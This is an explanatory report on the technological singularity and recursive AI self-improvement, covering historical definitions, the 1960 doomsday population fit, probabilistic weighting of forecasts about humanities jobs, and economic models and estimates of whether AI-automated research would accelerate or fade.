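# The technological singularity: how probable it is, and how to weigh conclusions about work and the humanities that depend on it

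## What counts as a singularity, and how conclusions depend on it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technical progress, driven by artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI, accelerates far beyond its present pace. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero, and in physics the centre of a black hole is called a singularity. People have applied the word to technology since the 1950s, with different meanings. Many predictions about jobs, universities and scholarship hold only if a singularity happens, and many others only if it doesn't, so its definition and probability matter outside computer science.

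### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The runaway argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could then do the same. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His best-known conclusion is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition doesn't specify how fast the explosion must happen, so one that took forty years would satisfy it.

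Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "singularity" popular. In a 1983 essay he compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, treats that essay as the origin of today's warnings about extinction. Vinge gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where the trigger is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. He called the event a singularity because prediction would fail there, at "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity"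 in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress that keeps speeding up. Vinge thought that such progress, without superhuman minds, would produce only a glut of technical riches.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from long-run trends. Each generation of tools, he says, helps to build the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve (slow growth, then fast, then flat), but a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so the overall climb continues. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady ten-year doubling gives about 15,000; the rest presumably comes from his claim that the doubling time is itself shrinking. He called the outcome "a rupture in the fabric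 of human history", but said explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that the break exists only from the standpoint of present-day humans. Unlike Vinge, he thought people could say meaningful things about life afterwards. By 2006, in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity*, he was describing the singularity as a "future period" rather than a point.

A reader can accept one of these accounts and reject the others. Kurzweil's trend might continue for decades while people and machines work together, without any machine ever redesigning itself unaided. Good's intelligence explosion might happen and be quite predictable.

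### Exponential growth, acceleration and blow-up

Some of the disagreement is about arithmetic. If a quantity takes ten years to double the first time, its growth after that depends on how long the later doublings take.

| Kind of growth | Length of each doubling, in years | Year in which it finishes | Thirtieth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | year 300 |
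| Acceleration | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 | 10, 15, 18.3, 20.8, 22.8 | about year 40 |
| Finite-time blow-up | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 | less than a second before year 20 |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. It feels fast only because the quantity gets large.

In the accelerating series, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third three and a third, and the nth 10/n. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. Kurzweil's figures for computing also describe growth that speeds up but stays finite on every date. By his count, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fitted a double exponential curve, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

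In the blow-up series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 10 years, the next 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of exactly 20 years. The quantity therefore doubles infinitely many times before year 20, when it becomes infinite. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, which Good, Vinge and Kurzweil do not require.

The accelerating and blow-up series are identical for the first fifteen years, so an observer in year 15 could not tell which one was under way, even with perfect data. By the third doubling, they differ by less than a year.

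### The population curve of 1960

The most famous blow-up in the literature is predicted for next month. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) models world population on the assumption that a larger population might grow faster per head, because people who communicate can form coalitions against nature. The usual assumption was that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The paper's equation is dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants fitted to the data. The fitted value of k was close to 1, which means that doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of people added each year.

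They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take 5.5. When τ reaches zero, N is infinite. The decimal converts to Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. On this curve the population always doubles in about half the time remaining, which is the pattern of the blow-up series in the table.

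The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 percent across two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have estimated the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Estimates that converge like that look trustworthy. Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that even in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, the world's population was above the predicted level.

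By then the curve had already failed to match the growth rate, which was what mattered. It required growth of about 3 percent a year in 1994, and rising, but actual growth had been slowing since the 1960s. *1960: The year the singularity was cancelled* (Scott Alexander, 2019) takes its title from that slowdown. The failure was hard to see in the total population for decades because a total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate. The formula gives roughly 205 billion people for January 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

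Calling this a failed prophecy would be unfair, because the article's subtitle gives the date only on condition that population "grows as it has grown", and UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile from the university's alumni association, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. For fun, the authors also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. Their serious proposal was to hold families to a little over two children. The equation led to infinity only if nothing interrupted the feedback, and that assumption was false. In Alexander's reading, more people had meant faster technical progress, which supported more people, and the loop weakened when population growth slowed. He suggests that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers.

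That suggestion has since become a mathematical research topic. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a model in which better software does more of the research that improves software. In their example, software that starts out improving at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months completes its first doubling in 3.94 months, because it speeds up along the way. Each later doubling takes about three quarters as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings would take 16.65 months in total. Li and colleagues say that such numbers are not forecasts of AI development. The underlying economic model comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Given the 1960 example, that seems the right interpretation. The date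 at which an equation reaches infinity is decent evidence that growth will depart from the equation before then, but poor evidence about what will cause the change.

### Definitions that a forecast can use

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition involves no infinity. In this report, a *singularity-type event* is any event in which AI-driven progress speeds up that much, and the mathematical blow-up is an extreme case. An *intelligence explosion* is the case in which AI speeds up AI progress by doing AI research. A *software intelligence explosion* is a narrower case in which the acceleration comes entirely from better software, while computing hardware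 and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

This definition gives an observer something to measure, which other current usage often does not. Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that June that humanity was already past it. An event horizon is a point of no return, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would show whether AI has crossed one. Klainerman, who quotes both men, objects that today's systems improve particular components under human direction, which is far from a self-sustaining process. By the measurable definition, Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

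A forecast also needs a time window, because "the singularity is coming" can never turn out wrong without one. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and that window has closed. Vinge conceded that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves about four years. A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, is not a forecast of a singularity, because progress could continue at much the same rate after AGI arrives.

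Given this definition and window, three futures cover most of what people expect. In a *plateau*, AI levels off not far above its present abilities. Vinge described an early version in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, leading to a golden age but also an end of progress. A plateau from here would start much higher than his, since AI already writes most of the code in the companies that build it. In *gradual automation*, AI takes over most tasks across decades without runaway acceleration. In a *singularity*, a singularity-type event occurs.

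The line between a singularity and slower change is not sharp. Gradual automation may end with machines doing as much of the world's work as they would after a singularity, in which case the two would differ in how long people have to adjust. A singularity-type event might also happen inside AI research while the rest of the world continues to change slowly for some time. Chan and colleagues note that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow technology in general even after AI becomes superhuman.

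### From the event to a conclusion

Let S stand for "a singularity-type event happens before 2050" and C for some conclusion about the world. C can come true with S or without it, and adding up the two ways gives the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × P(not-S).

As an invented example, let C be "most university posts in the humanities are gone by 2050". Suppose C has a probability of 0.8 if there is a singularity and 0.2 if there isn't, since slower automation, budget cuts, falling enrolment or something else could also close departments. Someone who gives the singularity a probability of 0.3 should then give C a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Someone who gives the singularity 0.6 should give C 0.56. Doubling the probability of a singularity therefore makes C only about 1.5 times as likely.

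The same formula can be written another way:

P(C) = P(C given not-S) + P(S) × [P(C given S) − P(C given not-S)].

The bracket measures how much the conclusion depends on the singularity. Here it is 0.6, so a ten-point change in P(S) changes P(C) by six points. If C is instead "most humanities scholars use AI to search archives", with invented probabilities of 0.95 given S and 0.9 without it, the bracket is 0.05. Doubling P(S) from 0.3 to 0.6 then raises P(C) only from 0.915 to 0.93, so people who disagree about the singularity can still agree about this conclusion. If a conclusion holds only if S does, its probability can't exceed P(S).

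"Not-S" includes both a plateau and gradual automation. The 0.2 might be an average of 0.1 for a plateau and 0.3 for gradual automation, with the two equally likely if there is no singularity. If gradual automation then comes to look three times as likely as a plateau, the average rises to 0.25, and the probability of C rises from 0.38 to 0.415, even though P(S) has not changed.

The 0.8 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and on Vinge's definition it is doubtful that anyone could estimate it. It is also the easiest to misuse, because it applies to only one definition of S. Suppose a strict singularity, one that transforms the whole economy, has a probability of 0.1, and C has a probability of 0.8 with it and 0.2 without it. Then P(C) is 0.26. A looser definition, which also counts any large speed-up confined to AI research, might raise P(S) to 0.4. If universities fare no worse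 in the added cases than they would without a singularity, so that C has a probability of 0.2 there too, P(C given S) falls to 0.35 and P(C) is still 0.26. But a writer who combines the 0.4 from a survey that used the loose definition with the 0.8 from an essay about the strict one will wrongly get 0.44 for P(C).

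## How AI research could speed itself up

Good went from one ultraintelligent machine to an explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), broke that move into premises that a critic can accept or reject separately. He writes AI for machine intelligence at or above the human level, and AI+ for intelligence beyond that of the cleverest human. AI++ is superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

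1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows more time than its reputation suggests. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Because the conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, a lasting government ban on the research would not refute the argument. For the same reason, nobody can get a probability from the conclusion without first estimating how likely the defeaters are.

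The argument depends most on its third premise. The first requires little more than that some physical process can produce human-level intelligence, and brains already do. The second requires one further improvement, and a method that reached the human level through more computing power or more training would probably go past it. The third requires the improvement to repeat many times without fading. Chalmers defends it with a *proportionality thesis*: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is false, a machine 10 percent better than its designers might build a successor only 5 percent better than itself, which builds one 2.5 percent better, and so on. However many generations followed, the machines would never be more than about 21 percent better than the original designers.

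### The loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. Models in one research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's capacity is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

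As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in its software speeds up a larger share of the work. Older technologies had feedback too, since better chips run better chip-design software, but better chips did not increase the number of human designers.

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

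- A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is effective research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents.
- λ (lambda) is the return to a larger workforce. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
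- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- k is a positive constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k R^λ / A^β. With a fixed workforce, the growth rate falls as A rises, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The growth rate stays steady only if R^λ rises in proportion to A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

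If AI does all the research, we can assume that R = cA for some constant c. One reason is that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If software improves by making models more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that research power rises in the same proportion, though they concede that this is questionable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the efficiency version describes an explosion of labour. That version could understate the explosion, since very many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

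Substituting cA for R gives

growth rate of A = k c^λ A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is now a claim about the value of r, which researchers can try to measure.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take about 15 years in total. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The eleventh then takes two years, and the total time grows without limit, so software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

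The two cases differ less at first than the words "explosion" and "fade" suggest. A thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes seven and a half years if progress accelerates and fourteen years if it fades.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is again 1.2, but all the doublings happen in less than eight years.

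### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by the number of published papers, and output by estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

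The uncertainty is large. The 90 percent credible intervals, which have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

The data behind these estimates are also weak. Counts of language papers leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. Their second method used OpenAI's own resources from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, while software efficiency in the field grew at 1.1. If computing power counts for two thirds of the input, total input grew at about 1.15, and r is just under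 1.

So r is above or below the threshold depending on how research input is measured. Both methods also use data from a period when computing power was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the computing power available for experiments were fixed, every estimate could fall to a third of its value, well below 1, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence for such a bottleneck mixed. The data seem to leave both acceleration and a fade plausible after full automation. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments than more statistics, for example giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

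### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the paper-count estimates to work out how fast the loop could run. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double the efficiency of training. Progress would be ten times faster once software was about 370 times better than at the start, which is 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which would take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

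The 17 months in this calculation start when AI does all the research, a point no company has reached. The calculation also assumes that r stays the same throughout the 370-fold improvement and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

The λ value of 1.40 is oddly high. It implies that doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of research by 2.6, but Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work among the frictions, and Ord describes λ as at most 1. Perhaps the counts of papers miss some of the growth in research effort. If λ is 1 and r stays at its average of 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 it takes five years, and software has to become ten billion times better first, so it might well hit a physical limit before then. A reader can therefore accept that r is above 1 without accepting the estimate of a year and a half.

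The tenfold figure also refers only to software. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If software then improves ten times as fast while computing power stays constant, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast, and a year's progress takes about ten weeks.

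### When ideas arrive at random

The equation gives a single date for the blow-up because it treats research as advancing smoothly. Li and colleagues instead model research as separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage, and ideas arrive more often as the software improves. The threshold is unchanged in their model, with an explosion certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Chance affects only the date, by an amount that depends on the size of the ideas.

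The table uses the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and gives times in months from full automation. The range leaves out the earliest and latest 5 percent of outcomes.

| Improvement from each idea | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Average time to detection | Average time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
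| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date of the blow-up is almost fixed if progress consists of many small ideas, because the luck averages out. With only a few big ideas, the blow-up could come within a year or take nearly five. Nobody has measured the typical size of an idea, and Li and colleagues treat it as a free parameter.

The last two columns describe an observer who must decide once whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer sees every idea arrive and knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up progress. If each idea adds 1 percent to the pace, the observer needs 130 ideas to decide, which leaves ten months. With doublings, the observer needs nine ideas, and by then the pace has risen more than tenfold.

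Real observers would do worse, because they see papers and product releases, some of which are wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

Waiting doesn't make the date of the blow-up much clearer, even for someone who knows every parameter. In this model the time left, measured in current doubling times, always has the same spread. Suppose each idea doubles software, and a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing before the blow-up. It has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In the example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months on the first day of full automation, so a government that starts then has less than a 95 percent chance of finishing in time.

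Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible dates much further. Li and colleagues converted one of the credible intervals above, 0.73 to 2.09, into a full probability distribution, which gives a 74 percent probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. Values of r just over 1 give waits so long that the average is infinite, so the median is the sensible summary. The 74 percent figure assumes full automation and no other limits, so it is not the probability of a singularity.

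### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equation also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a person or system has to test an idea, train a model with it and put the model to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, and his main result is that it determines whether a mathematical blow-up can happen. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many cycles fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite.

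Growth can still be extreme. Suppose each trip takes three months and squares A, which starts at 2. A reaches 65,536 after a year and about 4 billion three months later, but it never becomes infinite. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own equation. With a fixed three-month delay, A no longer becomes infinite in finite time, and its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

A true blow-up requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives a reason to expect them to shrink somewhat. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers might keep shortening both. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero.

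Ord considers it plausible that progress will start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the time between generations of AI systems, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off. Progress would never become infinite, but this sequence could easily include a singularity-type event. Ord notes that research running at ten times human speed, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

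His analysis also limits what measurements of r can prove. Acceleration over some stretch of progress is evidence that it will continue, but a blow-up depends on the whole path, including the part that nobody has seen. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those above, although his threshold is also 1.)

### Software, chips and the whole economy

The main routes to an intelligence explosion also differ in how long each round of improvement takes. Within software, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. A better method for the main training run takes months to produce a better model. Ord expects the quickest loops to stop producing gains soon, because they improve only a small part of the system and leave the model itself unchanged.

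In the hardware loop, faster chips run more AI researchers, who design still faster chips. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple version in 1985, which Ord retells. Researchers who run on chips twice as fast think twice as fast, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, as in the blow-up series. Manufacturing disrupts this pattern. AI can improve a chip design for existing production lines fairly quickly, but developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced circuits is Ord's example of a loop that takes decades. Chan and colleagues add that AI already helps design chips and that robots might one day automate their production.

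The widest loop includes the whole economy. Higher output supports more researchers, whose ideas raise output again, much like the feedback in the doomsday curve of 1960. The economist Michael Kremer found the same pattern in 1993 in population estimates going back a million years. To drive this loop by itself, AI would have to build power stations, mines and factories as well as do research, so the loop can't run much faster than construction does.

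The loops can speed each other up, since better software would help design chips and run factories. An economy-wide loop changes ordinary work as it runs. But a software loop needs only the computers an AI company already has, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it could be well under way before most of the world knew about it.

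## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to eventually push r, the returns to research effort, below 1. The dispute is about whether some obstacle will stop the acceleration before then, while AI progress is still close to its present pace.

### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity also fell in farming and medicine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that some parts of AI software have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast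 on that chip.

The estimates of r already allow for this decline, because β measures it. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

People still do much of the research today, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is too weak to sustain itself. They score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort. From the link between efficiency and index scores, they calculate that each extra point must make research about 15 percent more productive for progress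 to accelerate unaided. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is below the 15 percent needed.

The gap between the current gain of 9 percent and the threshold of 15 percent is uncertain. If r, the return to research, were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent and the loop would pass it. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the gap wider. But they also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold soon.

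Each doubling of the number of researchers may also speed progress by a smaller proportion than the last. The standard equation assumes that the proportion stays the same, whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, because research has to be split into useful tasks that people or machines can do at the same time, and the results then have to be combined. The article still concludes that automation will probably produce a technological explosion, but later than the usual models imply.

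### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and in a software explosion they would have to do this with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far extra thinking can replace extra computing. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, research hits a ceiling however many researchers there are.

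The value of σ changes what an explosion requires after full automation:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter. When computing makes up two thirds of the research input, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

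They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. If a company responds by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

A second version counts experiments as large as a company's largest training runs, instead of measuring raw computing power. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve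 nothing without extra experiments.

Both versions fit the data well, but the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also sensitive to method, dropping from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. That is below the threshold, but only by about one standard error.

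Limited computing power could slow the acceleration if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. If AI learned to do this from runs a thousandth of full size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

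Even a hard limit on computing power might not take effect immediately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an objection from Epoch that software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power ran short. But Epoch also says nobody has a good estimate of how far progress could go before then.

### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem, check the answer automatically and learn from the result. The method works fairly well for AI research, since an AI system can change code and measure whether training improves. It works less well for biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

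Better data may account for some of the apparent progress in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps only once. Building environments in which models practise tasks is more open-ended, and AI might learn to build them itself. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to confine an intelligence explosion to certain subjects than to prevent one.

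Training runs can take three months or more. At three months each, five or six new models could be trained in succession in the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold pace. Software would have to improve about threefold with each model to reach the required 370-fold improvement. Threefold is now a good year's progress, so it is a lot to expect every three months.

Developers can shorten the wait for better models by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. A company that doubles its training efficiency can make the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get both benefits in full. Forethought expects training time and limited computing to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say direct evidence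 on training time is lacking.

### Tasks that resist automation

GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Such gaps matter more as AI speeds up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which the total computing required is the sum of what two necessary processes use. Suppose each uses half, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls only to 50.5 percent of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. After this spurt, progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

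Karthik Tadepalli (2026) also doubts that many mediocre researchers could replace a genius. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he therefore models AI research as a set of tasks, all necessary to some degree, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

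The table applies his formula for research output, holding human staff and chips fixed and setting σ between tasks to 0.61, his preferred value. An output of 1 is what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | AI labour 10 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 207 |
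| 99% | 2 | 11 | 959 |

In the top row, only efficiency improves. AI labour grows a thousandfold, but output stays below 6 because people still have to do half the tasks. In the first column, only capability improves. AI learns to do nearly everything, but total output stays at 2 because learning new tasks adds no AI labour, and the chips can still run only as many AI researchers as there are people. Output becomes very large only towards the bottom right, where both have improved.

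Because ideas keep getting harder to find, efficiency and capability must also both improve fast enough to compensate. The *efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is r applied to the cost of running AI. The *capability returns* are the number of times the same doubling of effort doubles the human ceiling, which is the most research that could get done if AI labour were unlimited. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

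### What Tadepalli's estimates show

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The evaluation organisation METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. His estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

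Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, and research staff at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If the returns were about 6 percent lower, there would be no explosion in the central case.

In 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. This is a share of simulations, not the probability of an explosion. Only the capability returns exceed 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency returns in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

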